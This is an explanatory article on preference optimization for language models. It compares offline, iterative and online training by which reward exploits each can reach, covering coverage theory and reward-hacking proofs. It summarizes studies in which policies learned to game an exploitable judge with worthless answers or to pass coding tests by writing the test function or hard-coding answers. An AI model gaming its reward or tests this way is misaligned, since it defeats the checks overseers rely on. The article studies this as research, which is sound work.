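# Online and offline preference optimization: which reward exploits each can reach

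## Three ways to train a language model on preferences

Preference optimization trains a language model to give responses people like better. It comes late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers have usually also trained the model on examples of good answers by then, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimization adds comparisons, in which a person looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

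Developers train language models on comparisons between responses in three ways. In offline training, they collect the comparisons once and train on them without sampling new responses from the model. In each round of iterative training, the current model writes responses, raters or another model label them, and training resumes on the enlarged dataset. In online training, the model writes new responses at every step, and a separate model scores them immediately.

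All three can fail in the same way. Training raises a score that stands in for the true reward, which is what the people giving preferences want. The two rise together for a while, but past some point the score keeps rising while the true reward falls. This stage is called overoptimization. Its cause is exploits, which are kinds of response that score higher than their true reward warrants. An exploit is reachable for a training procedure if the procedure would arrive at it with finite samples and steps. Whether the three ways reach the same exploits matters in practice because offline training is much simpler and cheaper to run than online training.

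### From comparisons to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. To turn pairs into a score, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a person preferring y1 to y2 depends only on the difference:

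P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response about a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it about 88%, and certainty would take an infinite gap. Because the probabilities depend only on differences in reward, adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. Preference data can therefore determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

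Developers fit a separate model, called a reward model, to such pairs. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an added output layer that returns a single number. They train it by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset, which pushes the preferred response's number above the rejected one's.

Reward models never fit human preferences very closely. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons of summaries, and it picked the human favourite in 71% of held-out pairs. Some of the error comes from noise in the labels. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected those comparisons at OpenAI for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and their researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time on a subset of the task.

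### The objective and its solution

Maximizing a reward model's score without restraint would carry the language model far from anything the reward model had learned to judge. So the standard objective includes a penalty. Call the model in training the policy π, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and call the model before preference training the reference policy π_ref. The objective is

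expected r(x, y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy moves away from the reference, so researchers also use it as a common measure of how much optimization a run has applied. The KL weight β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those in the reward model's training data. They maximized the objective with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them and shifts probability toward those that scored well.

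The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes three steps. Fix a prompt. First, write the reward as β · log exp(r/β), so that it merges with the penalty into one expression:

objective = −β · average under π of log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

Second, let Z(x) be the sum over all responses of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Dividing by Z(x) turns the denominator into a proper probability distribution, which we can call π_opt:

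π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Third, substituting turns the objective into β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when π equals π_opt. The best policy is therefore π_opt, which is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

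A small β tilts the optimal policy strongly toward high-reward outputs. Suppose the reference policy gives two summaries equal probability and their rewards differ by 1, the gap that corresponds to a 73% preference. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy makes the better summary about 7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1, it makes it about 22,000 times as likely. Over a summary of 35 tokens (the word fragments that a language model emits one at a time), a factor of 22,000 is only about 1.33 per token, so a policy can reach it through small changes to each token's probability.

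### Direct preference optimization

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since it runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without it. Take the logarithm of the formula for π_opt and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The awkward term is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between responses to the same prompt. So Z(x) cancels. What remains is a preference probability that contains only the two policies, and fitting it to the data gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), averaged over pairs:

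−log σ( β · log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with r replaced by β · log(π/π_ref), called the implicit reward. A policy trained with DPO can therefore be used to score responses. The implicit reward is positive for responses that are more likely under the trained policy than under the reference policy, and negative for those that are less likely. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this substitution loses no generality if the reference policy gives every response some probability, because any reward function can then be written in this form by adding a unique constant for each prompt.

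The gradient of the loss raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a weight that shrinks once the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Training needs no sampling and no second model.

The equivalence with the penalized objective holds at the optimum, when the Bradley-Terry model describes the preferences and the data determine the rewards. Real datasets can fail to meet the second condition. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider a response that always wins. The Bradley-Terry model then implies an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of β. Small samples can produce this situation even when preferences are mixed. If people prefer one answer 80% of the time and the dataset holds a single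 comparison, that answer's observed win rate is probably 100%. They argue that the usual pipeline avoids the most severe effects because developers regularize reward models and leave them underfitted. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that pulls the difference in implicit reward toward a fixed finite margin. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which Zhao and colleagues applied to human feedback, uses a hinge loss that stops pushing a pair apart once the preferred response leads by a set margin. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, write DPO, IPO and SLiC as one formula with three choices of loss function.

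### Who writes, who scores

Any of these losses can be used offline or online, so the names DPO and PPO are a poor guide to which exploits are possible. For example, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares the two using the same IPO loss and the same kinds of hyperparameters. The offline version takes its responses from a fixed dataset, and the online version samples them from the current policy. The table sorts the regimes by where the responses and the scores come from.

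| Way of training | Who writes the responses | Who scores them | When the scorer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | People, other models or the reference policy, before training starts | Human raters or a labelling model, once | Never: the labels stay as they are |
| Iterative | The current policy in each round, often alongside older sources | Human raters or a labelling model, on each new batch | Between rounds, as new labels arrive |
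| Online, with a fixed reward model | The current policy, at every training step | A reward model that developers fitted beforehand to preference pairs | Never during the run |
| Live environment | The policy, acting as an agent whose actions have effects | Tests, a verifier or the outcome of the task | Only when developers rewrite the tests |

Training in a live environment, such as a code repository with a test suite, need not involve human preferences. It belongs in the comparison because the policy generates its own behaviour, as in online training, but is scored on the results of that behaviour rather than on a model's estimate of what people like.

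The literature does not use these terms consistently. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending batches of summaries to labelers and retraining on all the data collected so far. They called this the offline setting, though it is iterative training in the table's sense. Each round also included an online run, because PPO sampled from the policy and trained against a reward model that stayed frozen until the next round. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), instead classifies training by whether the responses come from outside or from the learner itself, and treats the older question of whether the dataset is fixed separately. Both distinctions matter for exploits, because a policy that trains on its own responses from last month is learning from itself but gets no feedback on what it would write today.

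### Inherited exploits, discovered exploits and extrapolation

Summaries of Reddit posts are a convenient example because many researchers have trained on the same comparisons, released by Stiennon and colleagues. Labelers who value information over brevity will tend to pick the longer of two summaries. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports an average length of 37.9 for the preferred summaries and 35.2 for the rejected ones, a difference of only about 8%.

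Length becomes an exploit when padding, rather than content, raises a summary's score. A longer summary is not always an exploit, because it may cover more of the post, and the people judging may want that.

An inherited exploit is one that the labels or examples in the training data already favour. For example, if raters prefer padded summaries to shorter ones with the same content, a policy that learns to pad from their choices has inherited the exploit. Any method that fits the labels well will learn it, and a closer fit makes it worse.

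A discovered exploit is one that does not appear in the data. For example, a policy sampling its own summaries during online training might end one by assuring the reader that nothing important is missing. No summary in the dataset did this and no labeler ever judged it, but the reward model gives it a high score. Training then makes the policy produce the sentence more often, and the reward model keeps rewarding it until every summary ends that way. This requires a policy that generates the response and a scorer that rewards it before anyone has checked it. Offline training has neither, because it samples nothing.

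Offline training can still move probability onto responses absent from the data, without any reward for them or evidence that they are good. This shift is called extrapolation error. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) give a simple example with three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. The DPO loss is at its minimum when the policy splits its probability evenly between those two responses. It is also at its minimum when nearly all the probability is on the third response, which was never compared with anything, as long as the first two remain equally likely. The loss constrains only the ratios between responses in the data. The question of coverage is how much of the response space a dataset must represent before this stops mattering.

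Park and colleagues found what looks like extrapolation in the summaries. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β and sampled 256 answers from each. The unregularized models wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data, well outside the range that labelers had seen, and smaller values of β produced longer answers. Imitating an 8% tilt in the labels cannot by itself explain a doubling. The models learned to favor longer answers from the labels, then extrapolated to lengths beyond the data, and real failures will often be mixtures of this sort. Zhao and colleagues (2023) saw a similar drift with the hinge loss. When they trained directly on the fixed comparisons, summary length kept growing throughout training. They used a ranking model to select the checkpoint they kept, which averaged 41.0 words per summary, against 23.6 for the fine-tuned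 model it started from.

Online training also inherits the labelers' preferences, because its reward model learns from the same preference pairs that an offline method would train on, as Tang and colleagues stress. The 2020 OpenAI summarizer, which was trained with PPO against such a reward model, averaged 33.0 words by the count of Zhao and colleagues (2023), up from 24.6 after supervised fine-tuning. The second variant that Zhao and colleagues trained suggests the same. For that variant, the fine-tuned model wrote eight summaries per post, and a model fitted to the human comparisons ranked them. The training pairs no longer contained the old responses, but the ranking still reflected the old preferences. With this change, summary length converged, but at about 38 words.

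Those longer summaries were mostly better, which makes an inherited exploit hard to isolate. Human raters who compared summaries from four sources picked the second variant's as the best 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length explained about a third of their largest model's advantage over supervised fine-tuning. After they controlled for length, people still preferred that model's summaries to the human-written references about 65% of the time.

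## Theory: when training can reach an exploit that exists

A reward model's score never matches the true reward exactly. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved that such a mismatch can almost always make optimization harmful. But their theorem is about which policies exist, and a training run visits only a few of them. Whether a run reaches a harmful policy depends on what it samples, how those samples score and how strongly the updates respond to the scores.

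### Almost every proxy can be hacked

The proxy reward is the score that training raises. The proxy and true rewards are hackable on a set of policies if they rank two policies in the set in opposite orders, so that switching from one to the other raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, all equally important to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

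The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't, but language models randomize, which makes unhackable proxies much rarer. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may randomize), a proxy is unhackable if and only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value.

A proxy can fail this test even if it ranks individual responses perfectly. Suppose a post has three possible summaries with true rewards 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model scores them 0, 1.5 and 2. One policy always gives the middle summary. Another gives the best summary 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time. The second policy has the higher average true reward, 1.2 against 1, but the reward model scores it lower, 1.2 against 1.5.

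The general proof takes some geometry, but the argument is short when any mixture of two policies is also a policy, as it is for whole responses to a prompt. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Both rewards rise steadily with λ in a mixture that uses the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Any other policy therefore ties with the mixture at one value of λ on the true reward and at one value on the proxy. If those values differed, a mixture with λ between them would score higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, which is hacking. So the two values are equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

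The theorem still applies if we consider only sensible policies, because it holds for any set with some volume in policy space, including the policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy. Skalse's later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, adds that it holds for the policies close enough to a given base policy. So a KL penalty that keeps the trained policy near the reference doesn't make the reward model unhackable.

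However, Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. If the summarizer above had to pick one summary and always give it, the imperfect reward model would be safe. Skalse thinks this result is unlikely to help much in practice, because it essentially relies on a proxy that differs only slightly from the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses finite sets more narrowly, with a proof that rules out hacking on a set of just two policies, the reference policy and the optimum of a repaired proxy. The proof compares the start of training with its ideal end and leaves out the policies in between.

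*Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticizes the unhackability condition as too restrictive, since only proxies that match the true reward up to scaling satisfy it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, even when training is very unlikely to find them. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking" and suggest that future work weight it by the probability of encountering the policies in question. The theorem does not involve samples, training steps or datasets, so it applies equally to offline, iterative and online training.

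### Three conditions for reaching an exploit

A procedure that learns from sampled responses and their scores reaches an exploit if three things happen:

1. The policy produces the exploit at least once during training.
2. The exploit scores above the alternatives, meaning above the average of what the policy currently produces for that prompt.
3. The updates that follow are large and numerous enough to make the exploit common.

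Language models assign positive probability to every sequence of tokens, so any exploit can be sampled, but it may take many draws. The example below shows how many.

### An exploit with a probability of one in 100 million

Suppose the reference policy produces an exploit with probability 10⁻⁸, and every other response to the prompt has the same reward. The exploit's reward is 20β higher. At β = 0.1, this is a gap of 2, so the exploit would be preferred 88% of the time.

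The formula for the optimal policy gives the exploit a weight of 10⁻⁸ · e²⁰, or about 4.85, relative to everything else, so its share is 4.85 / 5.85, or about 83%. An advantage of 15β would give the exploit a share of only 3%, and an advantage of 25β more than 99%. The share would be 50% at an advantage of about 18.4β, because ln(10⁸) is about 18.4.

That calculation leaves out sampling. The chance that n samples from the reference policy contain the exploit is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ, or about 1% for a million samples. A 50% chance takes about 69 million samples. Lowering β raises the probability of the exploit under the optimal policy, but does not make training more likely to sample the exploit for the first time.

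Exact updates would find the exploit without any luck. The natural policy gradient is a form of gradient ascent that measures the size of a step by the change in the policy's probabilities and not by the change in its parameters. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the exact update in multiplicative form. For a single prompt it is

π_next(y) = π(y) · exp(η · r(y)) / Z, where η is the step size and Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one

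With small steps this becomes the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a response's share grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average. If p is the exploit's share and Δ its reward advantage, then

dp/dt = Δ · p · (1 − p)

The solution is a logistic curve. Its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), start at −18.4 and rise linearly with slope Δ, where time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The exploit's share is still only one in 10,000 at time 9.2/Δ, but it reaches one half at 18.4/Δ and 99% at 23/Δ.

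That figure leaves out the KL penalty, which slows the climb as the policy moves away from the reference. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) contains the corresponding result for an entropy bonus, which pulls a policy toward the uniform distribution. Putting the reference policy in place of the uniform one gives

log-odds at time t = −18.4 + (Δ/β) · (1 − e^(−βt))

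With Δ = 20β, the exploit reaches one half after about 51/Δ and then levels off at 83%.

With sampled updates, every response has the same reward until the policy samples the exploit, so no response has an advantage for the updates to reinforce. The exploit first appears after 100 million samples on average, or about 390,000 training steps at 256 responses per step.

The table repeats the calculation for exploits that start out more likely, all with an advantage of 20β.

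| Starting probability | Share under the optimal policy | Expected copies in a million samples | Chance of at least one copy | Time to one half, exact updates, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 83% | 0.01 | 1% | 18.4/Δ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.8% | 1 | 63% | 13.8/Δ |
| 10⁻⁴ | over 99.99% | 100 | practically certain | 9.2/Δ |

Making an exploit's starting probability 10,000 times higher only halves the time exact updates need to reach it, but sampled updates go from very unlikely to almost certain to reach it.

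### After the first draw

How quickly a policy takes up an exploit it has sampled depends on the algorithm. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, in ordinary gradient ascent on a softmax policy, the update to a response's logit (its score before normalization) is proportional to the response's probability times its advantage. A rare exploit's logit therefore barely changes, even when the gradient is exact. If the exploit starts at probability 10⁻⁸ and competes with a single ordinary response, it takes about 50 million/Δ units of training time to reach probability one half, compared with 18.4/Δ for the natural gradient, where Δ is the reward gap between the two responses.

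Fast updates can also make an optimizer settle on a mediocre action. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that the natural gradient can fail when it works from sampled actions, while the ordinary policy gradient almost surely converges to the best action eventually. The natural gradient can learn so much from a run of mediocre samples that the policy becomes nearly certain of one mediocre action and stops sampling the others, so it never sees the evidence that would correct it. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) traces this to training on the policy's own samples, where each update changes the data for later updates, and proposes sampling from a separate policy that keeps every action reasonably likely. An algorithm that settles early on an ordinary response can therefore miss an exploit, while one guaranteed to find the highest-scoring response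 given unlimited time will also find the exploit if that is the response that scores highest.

PPO and its relatives follow neither of these update rules exactly, so the times above are illustrations and not forecasts.

### The conditions in controlled runs

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether the first two conditions predict which exploit a policy learns. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group. The only reward came from a second language model, which judged whether an answer matched the reference answer. Judges of this kind sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:".

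For 14 such patterns, they measured before training how often the policy produced the pattern and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product of these two rates exposure. Multiplying exposure by the 256 responses in a step gives the expected number of rewarded copies of the pattern per step.

The policy rarely produced these patterns on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model fell into any of the 14 groups. One run without planted patterns trained against a judge known to be exploitable. It produced five such responses in 76,800 samples and did not learn to exploit the judge, evidently because five were too few.

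Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns in the fine-tuning data, each in between 0.3% and 4% of the examples. Exploitation began in 12 of 33 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure (rewarded copies per step) took off first. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first pattern in 6 of the 12, and the policy's own rate of producing each pattern did so in 2. No pattern took off with an exposure below 1.92, and the first ones to take off had collected between 234 and 804 rewards beforehand. The time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, as expected if a policy needs a roughly fixed number of rewards before a behaviour spreads.

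The results on easy and hard problems were consistent with the condition about alternatives. On easy problems, where the policy already earned a reward for 61% to 67% of its responses, no pattern spread, even at exposures as high as 9.4. On hard problems, the exploitable judges initially accepted only 19% to 23% of responses, so an accepted exploit stood out from its group and received about 2.6 times the advantage. In one run, the pattern with the highest exposure did not spread because the judge accepted it on 30% of problems and already accepted 26% of the policy's outputs.

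As one exploit spreads, the average reward rises, so the next exploit must score higher to spread. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later displaced the first exploit. In another run, the better-scoring pattern had already disappeared from the policy's outputs, and the first exploit remained dominant. The theory of sampled updates describes this kind of early commitment.

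These exploits were inherited, since the researchers had put examples of them into the training data, and online training amplified them. The experiment provides little evidence about exploits that nobody has thought to list. It used one small model, 300-step runs and patterns already known from earlier work.

### Exploits that become more likely during training

The 10⁻⁸ example treats the exploit's probability as fixed until the first draw. In a language model that probability isn't fixed, because all responses share the same parameters, so reinforcing one response changes the probability of others.

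Suppose the exploit is a closing sentence in four parts, each with a 1% chance given the parts before it. Its probability is 10⁻⁸. If the reward model also gives high reward to harmless closing sentences that begin the same way, training on those might make the first two parts routine. The exploit's probability would then be about 10⁻⁴, and a million samples would contain about 100 copies. The same multiplication applies to exploits that take several actions in a row. In their 2026 survey, Zhao and colleagues separate how often the policy reaches a given opening from how likely it is to continue in a particular way once there. Reward for related behaviour can raise either. It can also make the exploit rarer, since a policy that learns to stop sooner will write fewer closing sentences of any kind.

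In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found evidence of such spillover in coding tasks. They trained models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems whose automatic tests had a known loophole. One loophole let the model write the function that tested its code. Across 325 runs, they recorded the step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploited the loophole. A policy that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach that point than one that hacked less. The same starting policy also reached it at quite different times depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of samples per problem.

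To predict when hacking begins, Deng and colleagues built a simulator with two kinds of update. One amplifies or suppresses what the policy already does on a problem, much as the replicator equation does. The other adds a tendency to hack on a problem because of rewards the policy earned on other problems. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the median onset for unseen runs of the larger one with a relative error of 11.3%. Some problems caused far more of the spillover than others. In the environment where a program could pass by hard-coding the answers to visible tests, clear hard-coding was at first rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass, but it came to dominate.

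Drawing more samples per problem could also make hacking start earlier, which fits the expectation that more samples produce a first hack sooner. Presenting easy problems first also made hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when hacks have few correct solutions to compete with.

Spillover weakens the argument that an exploit's tiny starting probability protects a policy in online training. Offline training doesn't sample from the policy, so any rise in the exploit's probability depends on how well the fixed data cover the relevant responses.

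### What the reference policy contributes

An algorithm that optimizes a reward model cannot distinguish an exploit from a good response that is hard to find, so theory about finding rare good responses also applies to exploits. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies how the model from which training starts affects two separate quantities in that search, the number of responses that must be scored and the number that must be sampled.

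The key quantity is the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between a response's probability under the optimal policy and its probability under the reference policy. Its upper bound is e^(R/β), where R is the range of rewards. In the example, the coefficient is 0.83 / 10⁻⁸, or about 83 million, and the bound is about 485 million.

Online DPO, which samples from the current policy without encouraging novelty, can need a number of scored responses on the order of the coverage coefficient. Foster and colleagues take this bound from earlier work, and it agrees with the waiting time in the example. Algorithms that deliberately seek informative responses can work with far fewer scored responses, and the number they need doesn't depend on coverage.

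Foster and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm in their framework must draw a number of samples on the order of the coverage coefficient or an exponential in 1/β, whichever is smaller, unless it scores a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. The proof uses a case where one good response is hidden among a vast number of others. To find it, an algorithm can either search blindly through the policy's parameters, which takes exponentially long when there are many of them, or keep sampling from the reference policy until the response appears.

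Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit. It draws many responses from the reference policy and asks for scores only when a pair differs enough from those it has already collected. This saves a lot of work when people do the scoring. A reward model can score responses with little compute, but the algorithm still has to draw many of them. Foster and colleagues also showed that changing the training loss is not enough to match SpannerSampling's efficiency. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm that explores only with policies from the class it is training can be efficient in both scores and computation.

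A low probability for a whole response is a weaker barrier if the search can proceed token by token. A ratio of 83 million, spread evenly over a 35-token summary, is a factor of about 1.7 per token. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that returns to partial responses it has already visited and explores from there. The number of samples it needs depends on the largest per-token ratio, which can be 2 or less even when the ratio for the whole response doubles with every token. The algorithm requires the optimal policy to have a simple token-by-token form.

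These results all concern a simplified policy, equivalent to a language model with every layer frozen except the last. The lower bounds also describe the hardest cases, in which the algorithm gets almost no signal until it has nearly found the hidden response. The spillover that Deng and colleagues measured suggests exploits in real training are often less isolated than these hidden responses.

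## Theory: how much of the response space the data must cover

A model that chooses among 50,000 tokens at each step can write about 10^164 different responses of 35 tokens. The summarization dataset that many of these studies use has roughly 93,000 training comparisons. Offline training therefore depends heavily on what happens to responses that nobody compared. Coverage theory concerns how well a dataset must represent the response space for a policy that fits the data to be a good policy, and whether online training can succeed with less coverage.

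### What a fixed dataset leaves open

The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues illustrates the problem with three responses and two labels, one preferring y1 to y2 and the other preferring y2 to y1. If π_ref gives y1 and y2 equal probability, the DPO loss is the average of −log σ(u) and −log σ(−u), where u = β · log(π(y1)/π(y2)). The loss reaches its minimum of about 0.69 at u = 0. Every policy of the form (p, p, 1 − 2p) with p > 0 therefore minimizes the loss, from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to policies arbitrarily close to (0, 0, 1).

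To generalize the example, Rafailov and colleagues arrange the dataset as a matrix with a column for every possible prompt-response pair and a row for every comparison. Each row has +1 under the preferred response, −1 under the rejected one and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the matrix by the vector of log(π/π_ref) values gives the differences that the loss depends on. Any change to this vector that the matrix maps to zero leaves the loss unchanged. These changes form the matrix's null space, which is very large because the matrix has far more columns than rows.

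They then show that a DPO-style loss has infinitely many minima that put weight on unseen responses if two conditions hold. Every prompt must have at least one response outside the data, which is practically always true. There must also be a change in the null space that affects only responses in the data. The proof uses this change to shift probability from some compared responses to the unseen ones. The loss stays the same because no row of the matrix involves the unseen responses.

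The condition about the null space always holds. Each row contains one +1 and one −1 for the same prompt, so subtracting a constant from the log-probabilities of all the compared responses to that prompt leaves their differences unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues call this condition the harder one and use contradictory labels to meet it. Those labels are useful for a different reason. Without them, the DPO loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the preferred response's lead grows.

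Preference data never determine a constant added to the scores of all the responses they compare for a prompt. In a separate reward model, adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt is harmless, because it cancels when the policy's probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. DPO, however, can subtract a constant from the compared responses alone. Its implicit rewards are logarithms of probability ratios, so lowering them for all the compared responses moves probability to other responses. The comparisons don't determine a reward model's score for an unseen response either, but a policy trained on that score still incurs a KL penalty for moving toward the response.

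### Global coverage and coverage near the reference policy

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a theorem about this difference. They assume that the compared responses come from π_ref, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the true reward lies between −R and R. They measure success by J(π), the average true reward minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref.

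Their stronger condition is global coverage. It holds with constant C_glo if, for every policy under consideration, every prompt and every response,

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo

If the policies under consideration include one that always gives a particular response, π_ref must give that response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. With no restriction on policies, C_glo is therefore at least as large as the number of possible responses, which is 10^164 for the 35-token summaries. Global coverage formally holds for any language model, because it gives every sequence of tokens some probability, but the constant is far too large to be useful.

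The weaker condition, coverage within a KL ball, applies only to policies near the reference. It holds with constant C_kl if the same inequality, with C_kl in place of C_glo, is true for every policy whose KL divergence from π_ref is at most some budget ε_kl. These policies are a subset of all policies, so C_kl is never larger than C_glo.

### A small error that puts 9.5% on an unseen response

Song and colleagues state in Proposition 4.1 that global coverage is necessary for DPO. Without it, π_ref gives some response zero probability, and at least one policy has J(π) = −∞ even though its implicit reward is close to the true reward on average over responses from π_ref.

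Earlier counterexamples relied on large errors in the implicit reward or on noiseless labels. Song and colleagues allow only a small average error. They also assume that the implicit reward contains no unknown constant, which preference data cannot guarantee.

Their construction is easy to follow with numbers. Let π_ref = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and β = 1, and suppose people prefer y1 to y2 75% of the time. The optimal policy is (0.75, 0.25, 0), and the implicit rewards of y1 and y2 under it are log 1.5 = 0.405 and log 0.5 = −0.693. Now suppose DPO returns a policy whose implicit rewards are 0.1 too low on both, at 0.305 and −0.793. The probabilities are

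π(y1) = 0.5 · e^0.305 = 0.679
π(y2) = 0.5 · e^−0.793 = 0.226

These probabilities add up to 0.905, so the remaining 9.5% falls on y3, which π_ref never produces and which does not appear in any comparison. The mean squared error of the implicit reward over responses from π_ref is only 0.01. The ratio between y1 and y2 is still 3 to 1, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. But the KL divergence contains the term 0.095 · log(0.095/0), which is infinite, so J is −∞.

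If the implicit reward is too low by δ on every seen response, a share 1 − e^(−δ/β) of their probability moves to unseen responses. An error of 0.1 moves 18% at β = 0.5 and 63% at β = 0.1. So with a weak KL penalty, even a small error in the constant can move much of the probability to unseen responses, although the model fits the comparisons equally well.

Song and colleagues prove the same for IPO, even when the policy minimizes IPO's loss exactly with unlimited data from π_ref. Such a policy can still put any amount of probability on y3. They conjecture that other offline contrastive methods share this weakness, since all of them apply the KL penalty only where there are data.

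### The positive results

Theorem 4.1 states that global coverage is also sufficient for DPO. If ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward over responses from π_ref, and π* is the policy with the highest J, then

J(π*) − J(π_dpo) = O(C_glo · √ε)

The proof bounds the loss in J by the learned reward's error on the gap between two responses, one drawn from π* and the other from the learned policy. Neither policy produces any response more than C_glo times as often as π_ref does, so errors that are small on average under π_ref can grow by at most a factor of C_glo for each of the two responses. This gives C_glo² inside a square root, which becomes C_glo outside it.

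Online training gets a better result because its KL divergence can't become infinite. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between −R' and R'. Lemma 4.1 states that the policy maximizing the penalized objective then satisfies

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R'/β

Song and colleagues prove this bound from the formula for the optimal policy, but a shorter argument also works. The optimal policy scores at least as well on the penalized objective as π_ref, which has no penalty. So β times its KL divergence from π_ref can't exceed its gain in average reward, which is at most 2R' because rewards lie between −R' and R'. The same argument applies to any run that ends with a penalized objective no worse than where it started. With rewards between −2 and 2 and β = 0.1, the KL divergence is at most 40.

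Theorem 4.2 combines the lemma with coverage in the KL ball. If the reward model's mean squared error over responses from π_ref is ε, and ε_kl = 2R'/β, then

J(π*) − J(π_online) ≤ O(C_kl · √ε)

The online bound is therefore never worse than the bound for DPO, and it can be much better.

### Where the separation comes from

Song and colleagues explicitly assume a bounded reward only for the online method. If a reward model could give y3 an arbitrarily high score, the online policy would also put nearly all its probability on y3. They justify the assumption by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalize reward model scores, whereas the implicit reward β · log(π/π_ref) has no natural upper bound.

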